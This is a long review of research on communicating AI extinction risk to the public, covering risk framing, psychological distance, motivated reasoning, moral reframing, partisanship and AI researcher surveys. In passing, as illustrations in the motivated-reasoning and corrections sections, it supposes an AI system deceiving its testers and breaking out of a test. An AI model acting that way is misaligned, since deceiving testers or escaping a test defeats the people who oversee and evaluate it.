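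Uncertainty about the yearly chance also changes the long-run chance. Suppose there is a 10% probability that AI is dangerous, with a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, and a 90% probability that it is harmless. The chance of catastrophe in the first year is then 1%. Over 30 years it is about 9.6%, well below the 26% that a constant 1% yearly chance would give, because the extra years add no risk if AI is harmless. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether the danger exists at all, and repeating the same small risk every year is a bad model of that disagreement.

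Many estimates of AI risk already cover a century or more, so a campaigner who stretched the period again would count the same risk twice. Sceptics can also shrink the period. A 5% risk over a century sounds alarming, but if it were constant it would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, which sounds easy to dismiss. It is more honest to give an estimate for the period its author chose and to name the author.

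### Bringing the danger closer

Psychological distance is how far removed an event feels from oneself. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman distinguish distance in time, distance in space, social distance from the people affected, and hypothetical distance, which grows as an event becomes less likely. According to their construal level theory, people think about distant events abstractly and about close ones concretely. Someone moving house next year may think of a fresh start, but the day before the move they think of boxes and a van. Climate campaigners concluded from this that they should make the danger local, near-term and personal, for example by talking about flooding in the listener's own town instead of melting ice in 2100.

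The theory only partly supports this advice. Abstract thinking draws attention to principles, and concrete thinking to practical difficulties, so a message that makes climate change feel close could also make people think harder about the price of a new boiler. The evidence is also mixed. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) cites one review which found that people who feel closer to climate change generally do more about it, though some studies find no link or the opposite. According to another review it cites, researchers define and measure distance inconsistently. According to a third paper it cites, most people already see climate change as real and immediate, in which case there is little distance left to remove.

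Extinction from AI would affect everyone everywhere, so it is hardly distant in space or confined to strangers. It feels remote mainly because people doubt that it will happen, or happen soon. But the claim that people think more abstractly about unlikely events is one of the weaker parts of the theory. In 2020, Sofia Calderon and colleagues repeated two experiments that had supported this claim, using 115 and 120 participants where the originals had 20 and 34, and found no effect in either.

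### Two trials of personalised stories

Generative AI makes it easy to write a different story for every reader, and two teams tested in 2026 whether such stories make distant problems feel closer. Powdthavee and colleagues had American parents with a child aged 15 or under read about two versions of 2050, one where society had acted on climate change and one where it had done little. A control group read a neutral report. A second group read letters an AI wrote in the voice of an unnamed person living in 2050. The third group entered their child's name, age, gender and location, chose a picture, and received letters written as if by that child as an adult.

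The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050 but did not detectably change their support for a package of climate policies. On a scale from 1 to 7, the stranger's letters changed support by −0.01 points and the child's letters by −0.05, and the ranges of plausible values ruled out gains above about 0.2. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Donations were 3 to 4 percentage points higher after the letters, but that difference could easily be chance. Letters from a parent's own child did no better than letters from a stranger.

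The letters had no clear effect on fear, hope, guilt or motivation to act. Parents who read their child's letters felt slightly less relaxed, but no other emotion differed, and with so many comparisons this difference may also be chance. Readers of either kind of letter rated the good future as less likely than readers of the report did, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned that analysis, but it suggests a risk in contrasting a vivid paradise with a vivid disaster, as some messages about AI do.

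Dropout may have biased the trial's main result. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the analysis includes only the 1,654 who opened both scenarios: 659 in the control group, 515 with letters from a stranger and 480 with letters from their child. If the groups began at roughly equal sizes, many more people gave up on the letters than on the report, so the remaining groups may differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented. Presumably, the parents who persisted with the letters were unusually interested in them, which would make the lack of an effect more striking, but nobody can be sure. The control group also received the same facts, so the trial tested the effect of the letter format, not the effect of learning about 2050. In the 63-country climate trial, people who wrote a letter to a future generation themselves did become more supportive of policy.

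People also did some of the writing in the second project. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a web application of the same name. Participants first answered questions about their circumstances. The software used the answers to write the opening of a story about the participant's life and to plan how it might continue. Participants then wrote for six or seven minutes while the software suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

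One trial, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. Participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The other had 894 participants, who imagined a day disrupted by a cyberattack on satellites. Each trial had two control groups. One read a ready-made story about the same issue, and the other used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The differences below are in standard deviations, the same units as *d*:

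| Outcome | Compared with the ready-made story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the issue felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security: how close the issue felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The stories made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy attitudes much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in people's views on science funding. In the science trial, the stories changed attitudes among people who said they knew little about the subject (by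 0.32 compared with the ready-made story) and had almost no effect on the rest.

This explanation would also fit the letters trial, since Americans are very familiar with climate change. But Ashkinaze and colleagues did not vary how settled people's views were, and they changed the questions between trials. The science trial measured attitudes with two questions, including how much people had benefited from American science. The satellite trial used seven, including whether people would vote against a candidate who cut funding. Both trials measured everything immediately after the task.

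For AI risk, the result suggests that personal stories would work best on people who have not yet formed a view. There are probably fewer of them than before the incidents of summer 2026. A satellite failure is also much easier to write a story about than extinction. Many participants discovered that their bank card or phone depended on satellites, and could imagine getting through the day without them. Nobody can write about their own life after human extinction, so the writer has to stop at an earlier stage or describe a smaller disaster. A message could use a real AI incident as the smaller disaster, but that would make the incident feel closer while extinction still felt as remote as before.

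Detail can also make a story less believable. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked what had not worked in the satellite stories, 37% of the usable complaints were about implausibility. One participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the science trial, the 14-month wait helped some people picture the problem but gave others a specific claim to reject. Some participants also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they overlooked the policy. An AI story would need to show how a decision by a company or government led to the harm, or readers might finish it frightened but not knowing what to support.

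Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that someone could also use the As-If Machine to make an invented risk feel personal. A campaigner should therefore not treat a reader's sense of closeness to a risk as evidence that the reader now judges it better.

### When the number of deaths stops mattering

People often barely respond to the size of a harm, a tendency known as scope insensitivity. This can weaken warnings about AI, which often rely on the size of the catastrophe to make up for its low or unknown probability. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seem to imagine one oil-soaked bird and put a price on how it makes them feel, and the number of birds does little to change that feeling.

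In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than the same number in a camp of 250,000, because they paid attention to the proportion saved. A warning that AI could kill eight billion people has the advantage that it covers everyone alive, but it will not seem eight times as bad as a warning about one billion.

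To make a distant problem easier to grasp, charities usually describe a single person in need. The evidence that this works is weaker than its popularity suggests. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave more to one named girl than to a cause described with statistics, but when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people, they found no difference. Describing a single victim is also a strange way to convey extinction, which differs from other disasters in that nobody survives.

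In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber examined whether people think extinction is uniquely bad. Using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, they asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Almost everyone agrees that the last is worst, but people can disagree about whether the difference between the first two outcomes is greater than the difference between the last two. Going from 80% to 100% kills fewer additional people but also ends humanity's future, so someone who considers that difference greater thinks extinction is uniquely bad.

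In their main British experiment, only about 23% of people chose the second step. The share changed with the wording:

- When the question was about zebras instead of humans, it rose to about 44%.
- When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, it was about 47%.
- When the question reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, it was about 50%.
- When people read that a surviving humanity would go on to a very long and far better future, it was about 77%.

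Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually concentrate on the immediate deaths. The zebra and sterilisation versions involve less human suffering, so people pay more attention to the lost future. The other 77% in the basic version weren't necessarily mistaken, since some philosophers hold that people who will never exist lose nothing, and some participants may have agreed.

A campaigner has little need to persuade people that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Most participants already thought humanity should prevent extinction, and a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would be reason enough for a law. The argument matters more for someone who wants AI risk to take priority over dangers that would leave survivors, since that case usually depends on the value of the future. A brief reminder of the long term seems to help, but the largest shift came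 from telling people to assume a wonderful future. Outside a thought experiment, people would have to believe that such a future was coming, and the parents who read letters from 2050 became less confident of a good future.

### Growth that people underestimate

A danger can also seem remote because people misjudge how fast it is approaching. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, but most people expect something closer to a straight line, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. If 1,000 people have a virus and cases grow by 26% a day, many would guess a few thousand or tens of thousands of cases after a month, when the correct answer is about a million.

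Underestimating exponential growth mattered during COVID-19 because people who do so see less reason to act while cases are few. In three US studies in March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that people underestimated the spread of the virus, and that instructing them to avoid the error raised both their estimates and their support for social distancing. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when they read that cases doubled every three days than when they read the equivalent daily growth rate. People did better still when asked how much time a measure would gain instead of how many cases it would prevent.

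These findings are some of the easiest to adapt. Campaigners can use a doubling time to explain how quickly the computing power behind AI has grown, and can describe a proposed rule by how many more months it would give safety researchers. But while more infections with a virus lead fairly predictably to more deaths, nobody has a formula that converts more computing power, or even more capable systems, into a probability of catastrophe. Exponential trends also end, sometimes abruptly, when money, electricity or data run short. Campaigners who correct people's arithmetic should state which quantity is growing and how long the trend has lasted, and argue for the danger separately.

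## Reducing defensive reasoning

People can understand how large a danger is and how soon it may arrive, yet still want it not to be real. An investor in an AI company may not want to hear that its products could kill everyone. A voter who dislikes government may suspect that warnings about AI are an excuse to expand it. Health and climate researchers have developed several techniques for making such people less defensive. How useful these are for messages about AI risk depends on how much of the scepticism about that risk comes from defensiveness, which is hard to measure.

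### How motives affect reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Imagine two engineers who read that an AI system deceived its testers. The one who wants to be accurate spends longer on the report, considers several explanations and uses the best methods she knows. The one who wants AI to be safe searches his memory for reassuring facts, such as earlier alarms that came to nothing, and stops when he has enough. He also looks harder for flaws in this report than he would in a comforting one, but believes he is being objective throughout.

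Kunda stressed that people adopt a conclusion they like only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and that strong evidence can force them to accept one they dislike. Evidence about future AI is ambiguous, so people on either side can build such a case more easily than they could about smoking.

In some experiments, researchers made people more careful by telling them that they would have to justify their judgements to others. These people relied less on first impressions and, when marking essays, less on ethnic stereotypes. Philip Tetlock found that the instruction worked only if people received it before they saw the evidence. In one study, though, people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details. Someone briefing officials on AI could still try telling them at the start that they will have to explain their conclusions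 to colleagues.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks that in political disputes people often reason to stay in good standing with their own group. One person's opinion about global warming has no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends. People therefore often benefit from believing what their group believes, and those who reason well should be better at it. Kahan tested this on 1,750 American adults in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013). They answered three puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong, then judged whether such puzzles measure open-mindedness. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher, and others that sceptics do. Participants tended to call the test valid when they had read that their own side scored higher. Conservatives were no more prone to this than liberals, and the people with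 the best scores did it most. However, the average score was only 0.65 out of three, so the finding about high scorers is based on few people.

Kahan and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. People who were good with numbers interpreted data about a skin-rash treatment well. When the same data were about a gun ban, answers split along political lines, and the most numerate people split most. Other teams have struggled to replicate this. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four papers that did not find such effects, and a 2023 study that tried to fix the problems in earlier replications and also found none. The popular claim that clever people are the most biased is therefore doubtful.

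James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that most evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change is equally consistent with people wanting the truth but trusting different sources. A Republican who dismisses a climate report may be protecting his identity, or he may sincerely believe that its authors are unreliable. He would give the same survey answer in either case, but a campaigner should reduce the threat to his identity in the first and offer a source he finds credible, such as a scientist from his own side of politics, in the second.

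Defensive reasoning is easily confused with ordinary disagreement. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* suggests that experts may dismiss the risk to defend their field or a comfortable view of the world. But it also describes a conversation in which listening calmly to a friend who worked in machine learning showed that the disagreement was mainly about timing. The friend thought that dangerous AI was about 30 years away, if it ever came, and that solutions would become clearer as it got closer. He may have had a motive for thinking so, but this was also a forecast that they could discuss.

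Separating the effects of motives from those of trust requires giving people a motive at random. Researchers can't randomly assign a political party, but *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) randomly assigned self-interest in a trial of 4,000 Americans. In one part of the trial, about 800 people could take $20 that would otherwise go to fight climate change, and 41% did. A similar number could only choose which of two climate charities received the money. Everyone then guessed how many of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming, with a reward for accuracy. People who could take the money guessed slightly lower than the others (33 against 36), a difference that could be due to chance. A motive to excuse themselves should have led them to guess higher. In another part of the trial, the chance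 to take the money did not make people more likely to choose a video that played down climate change.

This is good evidence that people do not change their beliefs for every small gain. But $20 is trivial compared with shares in an AI company or a career building AI, and the trial did not test the effect of loyalty to a political party.

### Do corrections backfire?

If unwelcome facts made people hold their old beliefs more firmly, campaigners would sometimes do better to say nothing. This "backfire effect" became famous after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published five experiments in 2010. Students read invented news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some of the articles included a correction. In two of the experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among students already inclined to hold it.

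Nyhan (2021) argues in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that journalists and researchers made far too much of early evidence that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no such backfire effect. Nyhan now considers the effect extremely rare. Corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but the improvement often fades, and corrections seldom reach the people who need them. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

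People can correct a false claim about AI without much fear of making things worse, but they will have to repeat the correction. They should also expect audiences to accept a fact and still keep their opinion. For example, someone who learns that an AI system broke out of a test may believe it but blame careless testers.

### Self-affirmation

Self-affirmation aims to make people feel secure enough to consider a threat. Before reading a warning, they spend a few minutes writing about a value that matters to them, such as friendship or honesty. *A theory-based online health behavior intervention for new university students* explains that a health warning also threatens people's view of themselves as sensible and decent, so they attack the warning to protect that view. Writing about a value reminds them of another reason to think well of themselves, which should reduce their need to attack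 the warning. In AI, the obvious candidates for this exercise are engineers and investors whose self-respect depends on their work.

Tracy Epton, Peter Harris and colleagues pooled 144 tests in *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015). The effect sizes (*d*) were 0.17 for accepting the message, 0.14 for intending to change and 0.32 for changing behaviour. The effect on behaviour was the largest, which is odd because, according to the theory, people change their behaviour after they accept the message. Another meta-analysis, *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), also found effects on intentions and behaviour, but the size of one did not predict the size of the other. Self-affirmation may work in some other way, or publication bias may have exaggerated the effect on behaviour.

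Less defensive people may also judge a message fairly and find it weak. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* reports a trial on exercise in which self-affirmation slightly lowered how much participants expected to exercise and had no significant overall effect on the other outcomes.

Results on climate change and politics are weaker. Paul Sparks and colleagues (2010) found that self-affirmation made people in small British samples less inclined to deny climate change. Nyhan and Reifler (2019) compared self-affirmation with simple graphs on three contested subjects, including global temperatures. The graphs made people's beliefs more accurate, but self-affirmation had no consistent effect. In 2022 Benjamin Lyons, Christina Farhart and colleagues published studies of political attitudes and beliefs by separate teams, and all the studies found little effect.

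Even if self-affirmation worked, it would be hard to use in a mass campaign. According to *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, a paper on public service announcements, it fails when the value people affirm matters less to them than the one under threat. A researcher who cares most about her work won't feel much safer after writing about her garden. Unlike a mass campaign, a speaker who meets her in person can find out what she values and truthfully tell her what is good about her work.

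### When people would rather not know

Some people avoid a warning instead of arguing with it. Information avoidance is any behaviour that prevents or delays learning available but possibly unwelcome information. For example, many people with a parent who has Huntington's disease, which is fatal and incurable, choose not to take the genetic test. Dread probably leads some people to avoid information about AI risk too.

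In experiments published in 2012, Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd found that people who had written about an important value were less likely to refuse to learn their risk of a disease. In 2013 they found that people were also less likely to refuse if they thought through their reasons for and against finding out before they chose. Darya Melnyk and Shepperd (2012) found that women were less likely to avoid learning their risk of breast cancer if they had read about causes they could control.

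Knowing her risk of breast cancer is useful to a woman because she can discuss it with a doctor. An ordinary reader can do much less with an estimate of the chance of extinction, so avoiding it is not obviously a mistake. The breast cancer study suggests telling readers early what they could do, ideally in the headline or invitation, because people who avoid the subject will not reach the last paragraph. Asking people to consider their reasons for reading or avoiding an article is more honest than tricking them into reading it, because they may still decide not to. Someone who already sleeps badly over the news may be right to skip it.

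### Changing the remedy

People sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) called this solution aversion. In one of their experiments, participants read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures together with a policy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market and green technology. The policy made no difference to Democrats' acceptance of the forecast. They also found the tendency on the left, where supporters of gun control thought violent break-ins were less of a problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

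The experiments were small, so the gap between 22% and 55% is probably not a reliable guide to its usual size. The remedy may also have affected people by suggesting who was speaking, as Druckman and McGrath's objection implies. In 2015 a team led by Kahan reported a similar result from a larger experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and England. People with opposed values disagreed less about a climate study after reading about geoengineering than after reading about limits on emissions.

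Dislike of regulation is the obvious motive to address in messages about AI risk. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone and that governments must therefore control all powerful computers may reject both claims because they dislike the second. A campaigner could instead mention legal liability, independent testing or prizes for safety research. The wording of a rule also matters, since conservatives in dial tests in 2026 preferred specific rules to "more regulation".

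Campaigners have to believe in the remedy they propose. A campaigner who thinks only a worldwide halt would prevent extinction would mislead people by offering voluntary standards. Changing the remedy is also unlikely to win over investors, because most rules strict enough to help would cost them money.

### Arguing from the audience's own values

Moral reframing supports the same remedy with a different moral argument. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer noticed that environmental messages usually appeal to compassion and preventing harm, values that liberals emphasise. In 2013 they reported that when a message described pollution as contaminating something pure, conservatives supported environmental protection about as much as liberals did.

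Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer (2023) ran two experiments with about 4,100 Americans, using an invented presidential candidate with left-wing economic policies. Conservatives and moderates supported him more when he justified the same policies in terms of patriotism, family and respect for tradition.

People rarely appeal to their audience's values unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only about 9% appealed to conservative values. A campaigner who writes about AI for people unlike herself should therefore ask some of them to read the draft. A religious conservative might respond to the argument that companies should not create a successor to humanity, and a trade unionist to the unfairness of letting a few owners take risks with everyone's lives. However, some appeals could lead people to support the opposite of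 what many campaigners want. For example, an appeal to patriotism could persuade them that their country must build powerful AI before China does.

In 2017, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding proposed a broader approach called "jiu jitsu" persuasion, after the martial art in which fighters use an opponent's own force. They distinguish what people say from the "attitude roots" underneath, such as fears, ideologies, financial interests and the need to belong. More evidence often doesn't change these motives, so the persuader instead identifies the motive and shows how it could support a different conclusion.

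Communicators could tell people attached to technological progress that air travel became so popular partly because strict rules made it safe. They could point investors to what the accident at Three Mile Island did to the American nuclear industry. Listeners can accept either argument without giving up their interest in progress or profit, but both arguments support careful development more than a long pause.

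Evidence for this kind of reframing is mixed. Bain and colleagues (2012) found that people who denied climate change were more willing to act on it when they expected the result to be a more considerate society or economic and technological progress. But Bernauer and McGrath (2016) tested similar reframings on Americans and found no significant gain in support for climate policy. Even when reframing works, people may support the policy without believing in the danger, and then drop it when it becomes expensive. Reframing also works for false messages, as tobacco companies showed when they sold cigarettes as a symbol of independence.

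### People who want the risk to be real

The machine-learning researcher in *AI scares and changing public beliefs* thought people who warned of extinction seemed like a cult. In his view, they had talked themselves into something ridiculous through the same social and mental biases that had polarised views on climate change.

Believers have motives too, beyond the professional interest that Yampolskiy declared. Some would lose friends if they changed their minds. The head of an AI company may enjoy thinking that its products could decide the fate of the world. Someone who distrusts large companies may welcome a reason to restrict them, just as a libertarian may welcome a reason not to. Dread can make a frightening forecast seem more believable to some people, although it leads others to look away.

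The techniques should also work on campaigners. Before reading a sceptic's best argument, a campaigner could reflect on what would still be worthwhile in her life if the sceptic were right. To check for the reverse of solution aversion, which is believing in a danger because one likes the remedy, she could imagine that the only remedy was one she hated, such as giving a single army secret control of all advanced AI, and ask whether the danger still seemed as likely. A sceptic who dislikes regulation could imagine that the market would solve the problem cheaply, and ask whether the danger then seemed more likely. Both could write down their reasoning for readers whose opinions they don't know, so that they have no one to please.

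Having a motive for a belief doesn't make the belief false. Cancer researchers' careers depend on cancer, but their finding that smoking causes it is still true. Both sides in the AI dispute can find a motive for almost any opponent, so pointing one out does very little to show who is right.

### Why AI is not yet strongly partisan

The best recent evidence comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The subject was how AI and automation affect jobs and the economy, not extinction. Participants read nothing or one of three statements by an invented politician. An optimistic statement promised growth and new jobs, a pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a balanced one combined the two. The changes below are in percentage points, compared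 with people who read nothing:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Among people who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI. The statements had similar effects on the left and the right, and people usually moved away from the opinions they had started with. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 people about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

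Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little reason to fight over AI. Most people hold moderate views, nobody knows who will gain or lose in the long run, and warnings about jobs do little to win support for the parties' usual economic policies. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's potential to mobilise, although the paper's subtitle describes this as an effect of politicising AI in general. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a campaigner's warning, raised demand for action without significantly changing willingness to sign. The balanced statement also raised demand for action, so a campaigner who admits the benefits of AI might lose a few signatures but still gain support for policy.

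The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its main survey ended on 4 November 2024, so it cannot show how partisan AI has become since. Its use of an invented politician is a more serious limitation, because voters often take their views from leaders they already support. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if one party adopted AI safety as its cause and the other opposed it.

American health policy suggests that an issue can become partisan quickly. Nyhan recounts that both parties once supported paying doctors to discuss end-of-life care with patients. Then Sarah Palin, a former Republican governor, claimed that the government would set up "death panels". Congress dropped the provision from Obama's health reform, and the government did not approve the payments until 2015.

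Kahan has contrasted two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses. American health authorities added the hepatitis B vaccine to routine childhood vaccination with little controversy. The vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, became a political issue after its manufacturer lobbied states to require it for schoolgirls. Parents first heard about the vaccine through a dispute between politicians, and many took their usual political side.

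Campaigners on AI have some influence over how voters first encounter the issue. They can look for sponsors in both parties before publicising a bill, and avoid adding demands that only one side could accept. They can also avoid treating doubters as stupid or claiming more certainty than they have, which *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes as an easy way to turn an audience against a message. Seeking support from both parties may be slower than working with whichever is keener. But a law that passes with one party's votes is easier for the other to repeal, and by then its voters may have learned to see concern about AI as something their opponents believe.

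## Expert agreement and trusted messengers

Voters who have no party line to follow on AI may ask what the experts think. Climate campaigners can answer that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. This is a consensus message, a statement of how many experts agree on a claim. AI campaigners can't simply copy it, because AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction. Campaigners also have to decide who should speak, since many of the best-informed people work for the companies the warnings are about.

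### The gateway belief model

A consensus message relies on a mental shortcut. According to *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, people who don't want to study a question closely tend to take expert agreement as a sign that the experts are right. The message also has to tell people something new, and on climate change it usually does. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* cites a 2013 survey in which only 22% of American adults thought that more than 80% of climate scientists agreed.

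The gateway belief model comes from *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015). In this model, a message about the scientific consensus first raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. People then become more certain that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry more about it. These changes increase their support for action.

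The trial behind the model had 1,104 American participants, who answered questions on scales from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. Some read one of several consensus messages, and a control group read none. The messages raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points. Van der Linden and colleagues then calculated how changes in one answer went with changes in the next:

- Each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it and, directly, 0.07 points more worry.
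- Each extra point of either belief went with 0.08 points more support for action, and also with slightly more worry.
- Each extra point of worry went with 0.19 points more support for action.

Multiplying the numbers along every path shows that a 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement yields a rise of 1 to 2 points in belief and worry, and about half a point in support for action. The gain in support is tiny, even considering that support started at 75 out of 100 and had limited room to grow.

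The trial also randomised only the messages, so the later links are correlations, and something else could have changed people's beliefs and their support together. Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and reported that people who read a consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Van der Linden and his colleagues rejected his analysis. In 2019 they published a larger trial of 6,301 Americans, in which perceived agreement again rose a lot and personal beliefs rose a little.

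Kahan also expected people to interpret the message to suit their politics, which might make it fail or even backfire. The evidence is against this prediction. In the 2015 trial, Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats, although van der Linden and colleagues note that Democrats began with higher estimates and had less room to raise them.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested the 97% message on 10,527 people. It had a substantial effect on perceived agreement (*d* = 0.47) and small effects on beliefs about climate change (0.06 to 0.10). The effect on worry was 0.05, which could be chance, and they found no direct effect on support for public action. A second version, which added that 88% of surveyed authors from the UN's climate panel consider climate change a crisis, did no better. The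 participants were online volunteers and 68% had a degree, so they don't represent their countries, but two earlier meta-analyses that Većkalov and colleagues cite also found a large effect on perceived agreement and small ones on belief and worry.

Consensus messages therefore teach people what scientists think, but a single message does little to change what people want governments to do. Repetition might achieve more. Telling people that doctors agreed did change behaviour in a Czech trial published by Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues in 2022. They found that 90% of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. When they gave the true figure to randomly chosen members of the public, vaccination in that group rose by about 4 percentage points, and the difference lasted through nine months of follow-up. The consensus was real, and people could act on it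 simply by getting vaccinated.

### What AI researchers have said in surveys

The surveys that campaigners quote most come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In one version of a question about AI risk, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) re-examined these answers and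 found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026. The median answer to the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so they can't reflect the incidents of summer 2026.

Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but by much less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to give round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. One of the three versions of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023. That year, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), and 51% did in the later survey.

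Several researchers object to the surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains why he declined to take part in 2023. He thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who expect a catastrophe, and some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. The extinction question quoted above doesn't require that assumption, but Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and that complaint does apply to it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey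 left out conferences on AI ethics and might attract junior people with time to answer. Critics also note that AI Impacts has received money from funders who support work on existential risk.

The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in the later survey, which would be a serious problem if worried researchers were much more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of people who began the 2023 survey finished it. It also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, so committed campaigners can't have produced the result. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, their expertise may have little to do with it.

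Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the later survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample. Portfolio also mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud.

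### A share of experts is not a probability

The 97% in the climate message is the share of scientists who accept a claim, while the 5% in the AI survey is the researchers' median probability estimate. An audience used to hearing what share of experts agree could easily take "experts say 5%" to mean "only 5% of experts are worried".

A campaigner can turn the AI results into shares, but has to choose a claim or a cut-off first. These are some of the results from the survey published in 2026:

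| Researchers' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 51% |
| At least a 25% chance | 26% |
| Want more or much more research on AI safety | 72% |
| Would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly | 34% |
| Would be most optimistic if AI developed faster | 34% |
| Substantially or extremely concerned that AI will help spread false information | 83% |
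| Substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals | 46% |

It is equally fair to summarize the first row as "Half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster" or "Half of AI researchers put the chance below one in ten." Neither is comparable to the near-unanimity in the climate message. The researchers split evenly on the speed of development, which many campaigners want to change.

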